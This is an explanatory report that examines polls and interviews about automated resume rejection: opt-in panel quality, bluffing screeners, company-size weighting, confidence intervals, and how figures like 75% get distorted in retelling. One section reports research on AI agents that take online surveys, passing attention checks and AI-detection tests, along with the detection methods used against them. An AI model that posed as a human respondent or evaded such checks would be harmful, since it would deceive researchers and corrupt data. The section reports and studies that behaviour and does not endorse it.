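The two samples may also have differed in company size. Allen compares a survey in which 18% of US firms use AI with another in which 78% of workers are at firms that use it, and attributes much of the gap to the second giving large firms more weight. Neither resume company published the sizes of its respondents' employers. But overall AI use was similar in the two polls, at 73% and 79%, so it seems unlikely that their samples differed that much.

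Pew separates the effect of wording from differences between respondents by randomly assigning each half of a sample a different version of a question. A pollster could do this here by taking 2,000 HR employees from one pool, asking half of them how many applicants AI rejects, and giving the other half Resume Genius' list. Repeating the test with hiring managers would show whether the respondent's job matters. MyPerfectResume and Resume Genius asked different questions of different people months apart. Their results rule out chance and age as explanations, and show that growth in AI use is unlikely to explain more than about 16 points of the 40-point gap. They don't show how much of the rest is due to the presumption of rejection, the milder answers, the meaning of "AI" or the respondents' jobs. The answers about layoffs are the clearest evidence that any of these had an effect, and they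 weaken the case for the 65% figure.

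## Who answers paid online polls about company hiring

The resume companies recruited respondents for their 2024, 2025 and 2026 polls through Pollfish. Differences in wording explain some of the disagreement between the polls, but the results also depend on who takes surveys on such a platform and why.

### How Pollfish finds its respondents

*How the Pollfish Methodology works*, a help page from Prodege, which runs the Pollfish platform, lists two sources of respondents. One is Prodege's own online communities, whose members earn points for surveys and other activities and exchange them for gift cards, discounts or donations to charity. The other is a network of hundreds of apps and websites for things like gaming, shopping and news, whose users get a reward suited to the app, such as an in-game bonus or premium content. A manager who told Resume Builder how her company rejects applicants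 may therefore have answered in return for an in-game bonus.

In an older description of its method, Pollfish presented itself as an alternative to paid panels, whose members it said rush through surveys to get their reward and move on to the next one. Its own technique, "random device engagement", reached people inside apps they were already using. That probably brings in some people who would never join a panel. But they still get a reward for finishing, and Pollfish now also draws on Prodege's communities, which are paid panels themselves.

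The word "random" in that name means less than it seems to. People choose to join an opt-in panel, and as Gallup points out, nobody knows how likely a given person is to end up in one. Pew Research Center, by contrast, recruits people at random by drawing home addresses from a nearly complete national list and writing to them.

Without that probability, the usual margin of error means little. If someone ran the same Pollfish survey many times, the results might agree to within 3 points and still all be 20 points too high, because each survey would reach the same kind of people. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) therefore lets pollsters report a measure of precision for an opt-in survey only if they describe in detail the statistical model behind that measure and how they validated its assumptions.

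When pollsters call an opt-in sample "nationally representative," they usually mean that it matches the population on a few traits such as age, sex and region. It may still differ from the population in other ways. In *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) quotes AAPOR's advice against claiming "representativeness" for such samples. Prodege's help page uses "convenience sampling" and "representative" in the same sentence. For polls about hiring, pollsters also can't match the sample to the population of people who know how their company hires, because there is no official count of that group.

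### Checking opt-in samples against known facts

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares survey answers with 28 figures from high-quality government sources, on subjects such as voting, health and work. In June and July 2021, Pew put the same questions to 29,937 US adults, about 5,000 from each of three opt-in samples and three panels recruited at random by post. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the randomly recruited panels by 2.6. Chance can't explain the opt-in samples' error, since the margin of error for a random sample of 5,000 is at most about 1.4 points.

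Errors of that size would not make a rare practice look like a majority one. But opt-in polls make larger errors on rare things and on young adults. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% agreed when Pew asked a random sample the same question in the same words.

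Much of the error seems to come from what Pew calls bogus respondents, who make little effort to answer truthfully and want to finish quickly and collect the reward. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley et al., 2020) looked for them in more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. It classified people as bogus if they took the survey more than once, lived abroad, gave several answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of the opt-in samples and 1% of the panels recruited by post.

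Bogus answers lean towards yes, so they do more damage than random answers, which would partly cancel out. Of the respondents Kennedy and colleagues flagged, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law. The usual checks also miss most of these respondents. A question that told them which answer to pick missed 84%, and a check for answering too fast missed 87%. Pollfish lists both kinds of check among its safeguards, along with AI-based fraud detection, whose effectiveness outsiders can't judge.

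A newer test suggests the problem is larger. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024, a month after Resume Builder's poll. The survey included four trap questions whose true answer is almost always no. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had made up, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one trap question. The respondents came from a different marketplace, so the figure doesn't necessarily apply to Pollfish.

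Mercer also found that on 13 questions where Pew shuffled the answers, an option gained 7 points on average when it appeared near the top of the list. If the resume companies listed the answers about automatic rejection first and didn't shuffle them, the order alone could have added several points to those answers. People who claimed a college degree also fell for the traps more often than people who claimed only some college, by 11 points, and Resume Builder accepted only people who said they had a bachelor's degree.

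People who answer insincerely also tend to claim to be young. In the Resume Genius poll, Generation Z managers were by far the most likely to say their company had an applicant tracking system. Some of that generational gap may come from respondents who are neither young nor managers.

### AI programs that take surveys

In a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI program he had built to take surveys by itself. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program gave coherent answers and passed both his attention check and his tests for AI.

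Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how common such programs are, using five tests that people rarely fail and AI programs often do. One measures typing rhythm, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that only software can read. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. On seven online platforms, each with 76 to 205 respondents, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific, which is popular with academics, to 41% in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of the online respondents who failed were probably people who had pasted in text from elsewhere. The study did not test Pollfish.

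The survey industry argues that Westwood proved much less than the headlines suggested. Gordon, who works for Prolific, argues in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that a program that can pass one survey would still need an account with a believable history, on a platform that verifies devices and watches for odd patterns. He also co-wrote *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), a letter that PNAS rejected. The letter adds that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check his results.

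Gordon's argument about money is fairly convincing. One program took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. It got past four of Zhang and colleagues' five tests every time, but its designer knew the tests fully and didn't try to beat the fifth, reCAPTCHA. Gordon's argument about platforms fits Prolific better than Pollfish, which takes some of its respondents from other companies' apps.

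Gordon also led a study that Prolific paid for. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably written by AI, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine its detector.

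AI programs can't have contributed much to the 71% in Resume Builder's October 2024 poll, because the commercial agents that Zhang and colleagues tested all came out in 2025. The total in the August 2025 poll was only 3 points higher, so there is no sign that AI programs were giving many of the answers by then. AI answers are harder to rule out in the 2026 polls, but Gordon told Retraction Watch that poor answers from people are still the biggest problem in online research, and that seems right for polls about hiring.

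### Questions that reward bluffing

Surveys of the general public can accept almost anyone, but surveys about company hiring need the minority of people who know something about it, so they use a qualifying question. People who answer it honestly and don't qualify usually lose the reward.

Langer gives the example of a survey that asks which of five hobbies people do regularly, including skydiving and tiddlywinks. A respondent who wants the 67-cent payment ticks all five, then picks a nonexistent brand when asked for a favourite parachute. The right answers to qualifying questions about hiring are at least as easy to work out. Anyone asked how much they know about their company's hiring practices can guess that "nothing" will end the survey.

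Even a little bluffing can do a lot of damage when few people truly qualify. Suppose that 10,000 people see the qualifying question, that 500 of them really know how their company hires, and that 5% of the others pretend to:

genuine: 500

bluffing: 9,500 × 5% = 475

Almost half of the people who pass the screening are bluffing, even though 95% of unqualified respondents tell the truth. The 5% bluffing rate is an assumption, but a plausible one, given that 8% of Mercer's respondents claimed to have served on a polar icebreaker. If 2,000 of the 10,000 respondents knew about hiring, bluffers would make up only a sixth of those who passed, so their share depends heavily on how loosely the pollster defines knowledge of hiring.

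### What a hiring manager can know

Many honest respondents also don't know whether AI rejects applicants at their company without human review. An engineering manager who received eight resumes from a recruiter and hired two people may not know whether 30 people applied or 600, or what the software did with the other applicants, so she has to guess.

A manager who guesses whether her company lets AI reject applicants could be wrong in either direction. She may assume that the recruiter read every application, when software rejected most applicants for scoring below a threshold. Or she may have read that AI rejects most applicants and assume that her company does the same, in which case the poll measures what managers have heard about AI hiring. Even the recruiter may know only about the vacancies she handles, since employers often set screening rules separately for each job.

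Someone with access to a company's hiring software could look up the answer. Kula's software, for example, records the name of the rule that rejected each applicant. But an online poll that takes a few minutes on a phone gives nobody a reason to check.

### Counting managers as companies

Suppose now that every respondent is genuine, well informed and honest. The poll could still be far from the share of companies, because it counts people. Imagine an economy with 900 small companies and 100 large ones, in which automatic rejection is much more common at the large ones:

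| | Companies | Managers at each | Companies that allow automatic rejection | Managers at those companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| Large | 100 | 500 | 60 | 30,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 150 (15% of companies) | 30,900 (52% of managers) |

A perfect random sample of these managers would give a figure of 52%, but that is the share of managers who work at companies that let software reject applicants. A headline saying that half of companies do this would overstate the share of companies by a factor of more than three.

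The sample also covers fewer companies than it appears to. Of 1,000 managers drawn from this imaginary economy, about 850 would work at the 100 large companies, so the poll would cover at most about 250 companies. Multiple responses from one company are rarer in the real United States, which has thousands of large employers, but nothing in the resume companies' published methods suggests that they checked for them.

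Pollsters could correct for company size by asking how many people each respondent's company employs, then weighting the answers so that small and large companies have the same shares as in official business statistics. None of the resume companies reports doing this. Weighting by age and sex, which is common in opt-in polls, wouldn't help, because a sample of managers with the right mix of ages can still include far too many from large companies.

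### Whether careless answers could produce the 71%

With so many insincere respondents about, it is tempting to dismiss the 71% as noise. The arithmetic doesn't support that.

Suppose that 10% of the companies in a poll truly let AI reject applicants. The question has three possible answers, two of which count as yes, as in Resume Builder's results. A fifth of respondents pick one at random, so two thirds of those say yes, and everyone else answers correctly:

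0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 66.7% = 21%

Careless answering has doubled the figure, which is a serious error. To reach 71%, the share of random answers, r, would have to satisfy:

(1 − r) × 10% + r × 66.7% = 71%

This gives r = 1.08, or 108% of respondents, which is impossible. If everyone answered at random, the result would be 67%. Random answers may have lowered Resume Builder's figure slightly, because they move any result towards 67%.

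Insincere respondents lean towards yes, so a fairer assumption is that they all pick one of the two yes answers. They would then need to make up 68% of the sample to raise the result from 10% to 71%. If they made up 18%, the share caught by Mercer's traps, the result would be 26%. If 18% of Resume Builder's respondents said yes regardless, about 65% of the rest would have said yes.

MyPerfectResume's results put a rough upper limit on how many of its respondents answered at random. The poll offered at least six answers, counting "we don't use AI", and only 3% of respondents said that AI rejects more than 75% of applicants. If random respondents chose evenly among six answers, about a sixth of them would have picked that one, so they could make up at most about 18% of the sample. The limit doesn't apply to people who always take the first answer or choose whatever sounds plausible.

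Bluffers are in that last group, and they could distort the result more than careless respondents. If almost half the sample were bluffers, as in the earlier example, and all of them said yes, a true 10% would appear as 54%. Even with such strong assumptions, the result falls short of 71%, so careless answering alone is unlikely to explain that figure. It probably has several causes acting together, including too many respondents from large companies and a question that people could understand in more than one way.

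### What a sound survey would need

A better survey would draw a random sample from a list of establishments (individual workplaces). The US Census Bureau has such a list and already asks businesses about AI. Because there are few large establishments, the survey would sample them at a higher rate and correct for that with weights. If it chose 1 in 10 large establishments and 1 in 1,000 small ones, each large one would count as 10 and each small one as 1,000.

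The respondent should be the person who configures the applicant tracking system, even if that person works at headquarters or for an outside recruitment firm. Researchers could then ask about records rather than impressions. They could ask how many people applied for the last vacancy the employer filled, and how many of them the software moved to "rejected" before anyone had opened their application. They could also ask how many of those rejected applicants failed a knockout question and how many had a low match score. "Don't know" should be an option for each question. From the answers, researchers could report both the share of employers that automate rejection and the share of applicants whom software rejects.

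The researchers would also publish the questionnaire. AAPOR's code calls for disclosing the exact wording of the questions and answers, the conditions for taking part, any reward, and how the pollster weighted the data, or a statement that the data were unweighted. The wording alone would let readers determine whether the 50% in Resume Builder's poll belongs in the total.

A survey like this would cost far more than a Pollfish poll, and random selection would not prevent every error. Employers can refuse to take part, and those that automate rejection may be the most reluctant, if only because their lawyers advise against discussing it. Similarly, all three of Pew's random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because voters are more willing than nonvoters to join a panel. Two of the three opt-in samples came within a point of the actual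 figure.

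## Enhancv's interviews with 25 recruiters, of whom two reported automatic rejection

In September and October 2025, Enhancv interviewed 25 recruiters and other hiring staff in the United States about their applicant tracking systems. Two of them (8%) said that their software automatically rejects applicants for reasons other than knockout questions, a far lower share than in most of the polls. People who use these systems every day should know more about them than most managers who answer online polls. Enhancv also asked better questions than the polls did, but it interviewed very few people.

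### What the recruiters reported

The interviewers asked each recruiter how their employer had set up the software, whether it ever rejected applicants by itself, and under what conditions. Enhancv recorded the conversations and coded the answers into categories, such as yes or no for automatic rejection. The recruiters worked in fields including healthcare, technology, construction and retail, some for employers with more than 50,000 staff.

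Unlike the polls, the study separates knockout questions, which are yes/no checks, from broader rules that reject applicants based on the content of their resumes. Enhancv's examples of the broader rules are rejecting anyone with a match score below 75%, or anyone with fewer than seven of ten required skills. The 8% covers only these broader rules, some of which needn't involve AI, since ordinary software can count skills.

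Eleven of the 25 recruiters (44%) had a match score available. Nine treated it as a guide, and the other two gave it more weight. One of the two rejected people below a threshold, while the other used the score to rank applicants but still reviewed them. Enhancv says the remaining 56% "either ignore the feature or don't have it available", but only those eleven recruiters had the feature, so the other 14 had no score to ignore. Enhancv's *The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered* (2026), a press release about the same interviews, nevertheless describes the 56% as recruiters who disregard the scores.

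The 8% is a share of all 25 recruiters, but more than half of them had no match scores to reject anyone by, so their answers are little evidence of what employers do once they have such scores.

Still, the interviews have advantages over the polls. Enhancv published its definitions, and an interviewer can ask what a recruiter means by "yes". The recruiters also described work they do themselves. Charkin Whitehead of Allegis Global Solutions said that the systems in question don't reject people automatically and that "we have to go in and do it".

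### How much two out of 25 can show

Enhancv gives the result as "8% ± 6 at 90% confidence", which is wrong even by the usual formula. For 90% confidence, the formula uses 1.645 instead of 1.96:

1.645 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 25) = 0.089

The correct margin is about 9 points, which gives a range of −1% to 17%. A margin of 6 points would correspond to only about 73% confidence. A negative share of recruiters is impossible, so the formula is unsuitable here. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the formula's ranges often contain the true figure less frequently than they should, especially when the true share is close to 0% or 100%. Textbooks commonly advise against using the formula when a sample has fewer than five expected cases, and Enhancv's had two.

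An exact interval avoids this problem by working out the chance of each possible count. If p is the true share of recruiters whose software rejects people on content, the chance of finding two or fewer in a random sample of 25 is:

(1 − p)²⁵ + 25p(1 − p)²⁴ + 300p²(1 − p)²³

The three terms are the chances of finding none, one and two such recruiters. The coefficients 25 and 300 are the numbers of ways to pick one and two recruiters out of 25. The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which the three terms add up to 2.5%, and the lower end is the value at which the chance of finding two or more is 2.5%. The interval runs from about 1% to 26%.

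*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains that the exact interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is, but is wider than approximate intervals. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 2% to 25% here. The choice hardly matters, because under either interval content-based rejection could be very rare or used by a quarter of recruiters, even if Enhancv had picked its interviewees at random.

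### Numbers that don't match

According to Enhancv's summary, the two recruiters who reported automatic rejection used Bullhorn and BambooHR, but a few lines later the recruiter who rejects people below a score threshold uses Phenom. If that is a third person, the count should be three out of 25, or 12%, with an exact confidence interval of about 3% to 31%. The discrepancy could also be a mistake about the software. BambooHR is missing from the list of systems at the end of the study, so the notes on who used which system may have been untidy.

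The reported share of recruiters who rely on knockout questions also differs, at 84% in one place and 100% in another. Both figures may be correct, because the 100% refers to knockout questions "used when present". Perhaps 21 of the 25 recruiters had such questions and all 21 used them. The press release omits that condition and says that all recruiters use them.

A more serious gap is that Enhancv doesn't report how many employers let the software reject applicants who fail a knockout question and how many pass them to a person. Letting the software reject them is automatic rejection by Enhancv's own definition. Kristin Palumbo, who recruits for an educational publisher, said that applicants without a required degree are "automatically knocked out of the process". The share of the 25 with some form of automatic rejection could therefore be as low as 8% or higher than 84%. The headline finding,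 that 92% don't have automatic rejection, holds only if knockout questions don't count.

### Who agreed to talk, and under what name

Enhancv doesn't say how it found the 25 recruiters, how many others it approached, or whether it paid them. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an academic study based on interviews with a similar number of recruiters at about the same time, does report these details. Of 560 people messaged on LinkedIn, 19 took part. Three more came through acquaintances and referrals, and each participant received $50. This sample isn't random either, and it includes only recruiters who had used generative AI in hiring. But readers can see that about 97% of the people messaged did not take part, and can consider how they might differ from those who did. Recruiters annoyed by the claim that software rejects most resumes may have been especially keen to talk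 to Enhancv. One interviewee called the claim a "scare tactic".

Enhancv also published many of the recruiters' names, some with their employers. Recruiters who admit by name that software rejects applications unread could upset both applicants and their own employers. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of research on topics such as drug use and abortion, concludes that misreporting is common and depends partly on whether people have something embarrassing to report. Surati and colleagues removed names and employers from their results and phrased some questions to make AI use seem normal. Even so, three of their 22 participants withheld details of their work, citing company policy.

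The interviewers may have made matters worse by bringing up what Enhancv calls the "myth" of automatic rejection, which a few recruiters had never heard of. If this came before the question about their own software, the recruiters knew which answer the interviewer expected. But one of the two who reported automatic rejection, an HR professional in New York identified only as Stan, didn't find the subject awkward and described rejecting poor matches as one of the software's most basic functions.

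### Why the 65% result is so different

Recruiters' reluctance to admit automatic rejection can't plausibly explain the difference between Enhancv's 8% and the 65% in MyPerfectResume's poll. If 65% of recruiters like these had content-based rejection, about 16 of the 25 would have it, and about 14 of those must have denied it or not known about it.

Chance is an even worse explanation. If the true share were 65%, a random sample of 25 recruiters would include two or fewer who reported automatic rejection about four times in a billion. The 25% from the Resume Genius poll fits the interviews much better. If that were the true share, two or fewer would come up about 3 times in 100, so 25% is just inside the exact interval.

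MyPerfectResume ran its poll about five months after the interviews, and automatic rejection may have spread in the meantime. Suppose the true share was 26% in autumn 2025, the top of the exact interval, and then grew as fast as resume screening did between the two Resume Genius polls:

26% × 58/35 = 43%

That is still 22 points short. The two studies must have counted different things or reached different kinds of people.

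Knockout questions alone could account for the difference. If 16 of the 21 recruiters who relied on them had set the software to reject anyone who failed, at least 64% of Enhancv's sample would have had some automatic rejection. A poll of the same 25 people that let them count those rules as AI could then have nearly matched MyPerfectResume's result. Enhancv didn't publish the actual number, but employers have an obvious reason to automate these rejections, since an applicant without a legally required licence can't do the job.

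### Applicants whom nobody reads

Enhancv concludes that rejections mostly come from people rather than software. But recruiters stop reading before they reach many applicants, so those applicants get no real decision from a person or from AI. This is probably the study's most important finding.

A recruiter in consumer packaged goods told Enhancv that some jobs attract more than 1,000 resumes, and that if the first 300 or so include strong candidates, "we'll probably start interviewing before we even look at the rest". Stan said his team would stop reviewing new applications after a few days if a job drew 500 or 1,000. If 1,000 people apply and the employer hires from the first 300 without reading further, 700 applications go unread. A knockout question that removes 30% of the same applicants would reject 300 people, fewer than half as many.

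Some recruiters try to avoid this. Mike Goodman, who recruits for technology jobs in San Diego, said he would probably pause the job ad at around 500 applications to get through the first batch. People can't apply while the ad is paused, but they also don't waste time on an application that nobody opens.

About half of the recruiters (52%) said that applying early improves an applicant's chances because they read applications in the order they arrive. Another 36% said it makes little difference because they read in batches or wait until enough people have applied. Enhancv also asked how many resumes each recruiter could realistically review before moving on to interviews, but it didn't publish the answers. The study therefore shows that some recruiters leave applications unread, but not how many of the 25 do so or how many applicants are affected.

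*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) gives a better idea of the scale. It uses clicks on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks, to estimate which applications employers considered. Before the release of ChatGPT, coding jobs received an average of 29 applications, of which employers considered about 12. Afterward, the average was 63, of which they considered about 17. Employers considered more applications than before, but a smaller share of them. Hiring for a short task is different from filling a permanent job. The site also ranks applicants, mostly by reputation, so software influenced which applications went unread.

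*Lost Opportunities*, from the hiring-software vendor Sprockets, reports a much higher figure. Managers at 305 business locations never viewed 82% of roughly 549,000 applications. Sprockets sells a product meant to solve this problem, gives no dates for the data, and doesn't say whether software or other staff had already sorted the applications, so this is weak evidence of how often applications go completely unread.

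Alvarez and colleagues spent four months with the European employer whose recruiters sometimes searched only part of the pool. They interviewed five HR officers and often watched them screen applicants. Most jobs attracted hundreds of applications, and the officers handled several such jobs with similar deadlines in the same week. Full automation was not an option there because screening was considered sensitive enough to require human oversight. Yet because of the partial searches, some applicants received no decision from either a person or software.

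Growing numbers of applications make this more likely. Axios (2026), citing Ashby, reports that recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. A recruiter who can read only 100 applications per hire would now leave almost two thirds unread.

The reassuring 92% makes this finding easy to miss. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, told readers that many later applicants never get a real chance of human review, then assured them in the next paragraph that their resume is "almost certainly reaching a human being".

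When recruiters read applications in order of match score, it becomes much harder to distinguish an unread application from a rejected one. Oregon State University's *Why You Didn’t Hear Back* (2025) argues that if nobody looks at an application because a machine ranked it too low, software has in effect rejected the applicant. That seems right from the applicant's point of view, and it casts doubt on the idea that a score is only a guide. Elizabeth McGee, a talent acquisition manager at a software company, told Enhancv that when she follows the AI's suggestions, she checks the resume herself "before I engage with the candidate". This protects her from contacting someone whose score is too high, but it doesn't help a good applicant whose score is too low if she never gets that far down the list. Enhancv doesn't say how many of the nine recruiters who used scores as a guide read to the end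 of the list.

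## Why companies commission these surveys and how the numbers change in retelling

Resume companies get publicity from surveys, which helps explain why they run so many and why the figures that reach the public are often the most striking.

### Polls as advertising

A company pays an online platform for about a thousand answers, picks a surprising result for the headline and sends journalists a press release. Journalists get a free story, and they usually name the company and link to its website. Search engines treat links from established news sites as a sign of trustworthiness, so the company ranks higher when someone searches for a resume template. Unlike an advert, the link keeps helping the company after it stops paying.

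The companies are fairly open about why they commission these surveys. Resume Genius lists "PR experts" on its research team, along with a data analyst who works on search engine optimisation, which means getting a website to rank higher in search results. Resume Builder published six surveys between 30 April and 18 June 2024, and every headline contained a fraction, such as "1 in 8 Workers Plan on Quiet Vacationing This Summer". The company also advertises that Bloomberg, Forbes and CNBC have featured its career advisers.

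The desire for publicity affects which number a company promotes, even if every respondent answers honestly. Resume Builder could accurately have led its October 2024 poll with the roughly one in nine companies that let AI reject applicants at every stage, but far fewer journalists would have covered that figure than "7 in 10".

Resume companies also have an interest in what the surveys find. BOLD, which runs Resume Builder, sells resume-building software. If applicants believe that software rejects most resumes, they have a reason to pay for a resume designed to get past it. But a company can also sell resume builders with the opposite message. Stojan, in *Your Resume is Not Being Rejected By Bots*, a Rolling Stone UK article marked "In partnership with Enhancv", tells readers that people make the decisions, then recommends Enhancv's resume builder for its focus on structure and relevance.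 So it's hard to guess from a resume company's product which result it would prefer.

Hiring-software vendors gain when employers adopt AI, and also when employers distrust the AI they already have. Greenhouse, for example, sells both an applicant tracking system and AI voice interviews. Its October 2026 survey found that most job seekers had been rejected without a conversation. A month later, 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland told Greenhouse they believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). An AI interviewer that can talk to every applicant looks like a solution to both problems.

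Vendors can also interpret an ambiguous result favourably. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 38% of candidates came away with a better view of the employer and 34% with a worse one. Greenhouse introduced these figures by claiming that candidates notice when employers do AI interviews well.

Still, a sponsor's motive doesn't make its results false, and some sponsors publish findings that seem to hurt them. Enhancv's 2025 interviews undercut any product that promises to beat hiring software, and Resume Genius published its 6% figure even though a higher one would have made better publicity. Few other organisations ask employers about automatic rejection, so without these companies there would be hardly any figures. The motive is a good reason to check the base and the wording, as readers should with any survey.

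### Who owns the resume companies

Resume Builder and MyPerfectResume produced two of the highest figures for automatic rejection, 71% and 65%, and they probably have the same owner. Resume Builder's *Privacy Policy* (2026) names BOLD LLC as the site's operator, and its *About Us* gives BOLD's address in Puerto Rico as Resume Builder's own. MyPerfectResume's press contact is at BOLD. A competitor's blog post, Sheets Resume's *Many Brands, One Conglomerate* (2025), lists MyPerfectResume among BOLD's brands, along with Zety, LiveCareer, Monster and CareerBuilder.

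Resume Genius says that it belongs to Sonaga Tech Limited, which has offices in Lucerne, Switzerland, and that its team is based in Taiwan. Rocket Resume, a rival suing BOLD under antitrust law, alleges that BOLD owns Resume Genius and lists it among BOLD's "sham entities". Both could be right if BOLD owned Sonaga, but a litigant's allegation is weak evidence. If the allegation is true, the 65% and the 6% came from the same owner, which would suggest that the owner doesn't dictate results.

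It is less clear who owns Resume.org and ResumeTemplates.com, a similar site. Resume.org's August 2025 poll also appeared under another resume-template brand, so those two brands presumably share an owner or have agreed to share data.

If Resume Builder and MyPerfectResume belong to the same company and use the same survey platform, they may well share staff or ways of writing questions, and could easily make the same mistakes. Their similar results would then be weaker evidence than similar results from unrelated researchers.

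### The claim that software rejects 75% of resumes

The best-known number in this field, 75 percent, is older than any of the polls. It apparently comes from Preptel, a company that sold help with getting resumes through applicant tracking systems. CIO's *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems*, published while Preptel was still in business, credits the company with the claim that these systems "kill 75 percent of candidates' chances of landing an interview".

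That could mean that three quarters of candidates lose their chance of an interview, or that each candidate's chance falls by three quarters. Neither reading means that software rejects 75% of resumes before a person sees them. Most applicants don't get an interview even where people do all the screening.

The CIO article is mostly about software that misreads resumes and ranks them too low. Bersin & Associates, a research firm, wrote an ideal resume for a clinical scientist job and submitted it to Taleo's system. The software missed several degrees, lost one job because the date came before the employer's name, and scored the resume 43% for relevance. The test showed a real problem, but the firm tested only one resume, well over a decade ago. Ranking a resume too low is also different from rejecting it, and nothing in the test could produce a figure of 75%.

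The claim had changed by 2014, when a reader asked a Fortune advice columnist whether software rejects most resumes before a person gets involved (*How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace*). The columnist replied that the "75% rejection rate" probably came from a Preptel study, and shared four of Preptel's formatting tips.

The HR consultant Christine Assaf later looked for that study. According to HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants*, she found that Preptel had closed in August 2013, a year before the Fortune column, and she found no "conclusive statistical evidence" for the claim. Assaf thinks the claim survived because resume writers and career coaches want applicants to believe that only these professionals can help them, and because applicants feel better blaming a computer than admitting they weren't qualified.

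Assaf's investigation is a good reason to stop using the 75% figure. But she also told HiringThing that people review "most if not all resumes", and she cited no study for that either. Some of Enhancv's recruiters start interviewing before they have read most of the applications, which suggests that her claim is wrong for many popular jobs.

HiringThing, which sells applicant tracking software, goes further and argues that people do all the rejecting. It discusses a Harvard Business School study in which 49% of companies screened out applicants with employment gaps of six months or more, and blames the people who chose that rule. They are to blame for a bad rule, but by this reasoning software could never reject anyone, because a person is always behind the rule. The argument also doesn't help applicants find out whether a person will read their resume. College Recruiter (2026), a careers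 site, takes the opposite view. Like Oregon State University, it considers applicants rejected if they are ranked so low that nobody sees them.

The 75% figure is still being repeated. Telfer Knowledge Hub's *Beating the Bots*, a careers page at the University of Ottawa, tells students that "it is estimated" that 75% of applications are rejected before a person sees them, but names no source. Alex Chepovoi, chief executive of Global Work AI, wrote in a March 2026 Fortune commentary, *75% of resumes never reach a human*, that applicant tracking systems decline 75% of resumes, also without a source.

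The next month, the number seemed to come from a survey. TechRadar's *75% of resumes never reach a human* reports that Global Work AI surveyed 1,000 US job seekers and found that automated systems filter out the "vast majority" of applications before anyone looks at them. But the 75% appears only in the headline, in quotation marks and with the same wording as Chepovoi's headline, so it may not have come from the survey.

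A survey of job seekers couldn't have established it anyway, because they can report how many applications they sent and how many replies they got, but can't see what happened inside an employer's software. *Qualified applicants also face AI resume cuts*, from the Korean news site Digital Today, gave a more cautious version. It said the survey found that most applications must first *pass* an automated system, which would be true even if the system let everyone through.

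TechRadar tells readers to use the heading "Work Experience", avoid tables and submit a Word document. Preptel recommended all three more than ten years earlier.

### How 92% of recruiters became 92% of rejections

Enhancv set out to correct the 75% claim, but its own number soon changed meaning too. In its interviews, 23 of 25 recruiters (92%) said their software doesn't automatically reject people based on the content of their resumes. HR Gazette's *What 25 Recruiters Reveal About Resume Screening* first reports this correctly, but later treats the figure as a share of rejections, stating that "92% of rejections are manual or eligibility-driven".

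A share of recruiters can be very different from a share of rejections. Suppose that 23 recruiters each reject 200 applicants by hand, and that the software of the other two rejects 5,000 each:

rejected by hand: 23 × 200 = 4,600

rejected by software: 2 × 5,000 = 10,000

Then 92% of the recruiters reject people by hand, but they account for only 32% of the rejections (4,600 out of 14,600). Enhancv didn't count rejections, so nobody can calculate the real figure from its interviews. The HR Gazette sentence also groups "manual" rejections with "eligibility-driven" ones, although software may carry out the latter with no person involved. A reader could easily conclude that people look at 92% of rejected applications.

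The Rolling Stone UK article drops the sample size and refers to "92% of recruiters". It also reverses what the 8% measured. Stojan says recruiters who switch on automatic rejection do so because an applicant lacks something like the right licence or eligibility, but Enhancv's 8% covered rejection on other grounds and excluded those checks. Stojan also says 8% of recruiters use match scores to rule people out, but only one of the 25 (4%) did so. Enhancv was a partner in the article, so it had a better chance than most sponsors to correct these mistakes.

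Other writers made the interviews sound more conclusive than they were. Employee Experience Magazine's *Myth Busted* states that they "decisively debunked" the claim that software rejects most resumes. The interviews couldn't debunk that claim, because it is about resumes and Enhancv counted recruiters. The website ResumeGeni calls the interviews "the most rigorous study" of the subject to date. It also attributes to Assaf a line saying the 75% claim has no "study, survey, or context", but the wording closely resembles HiringThing's own description of her findings. Some coverage was more careful, such as Williams's (2025) *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth*, which gave the number of recruiters in its first sentence.

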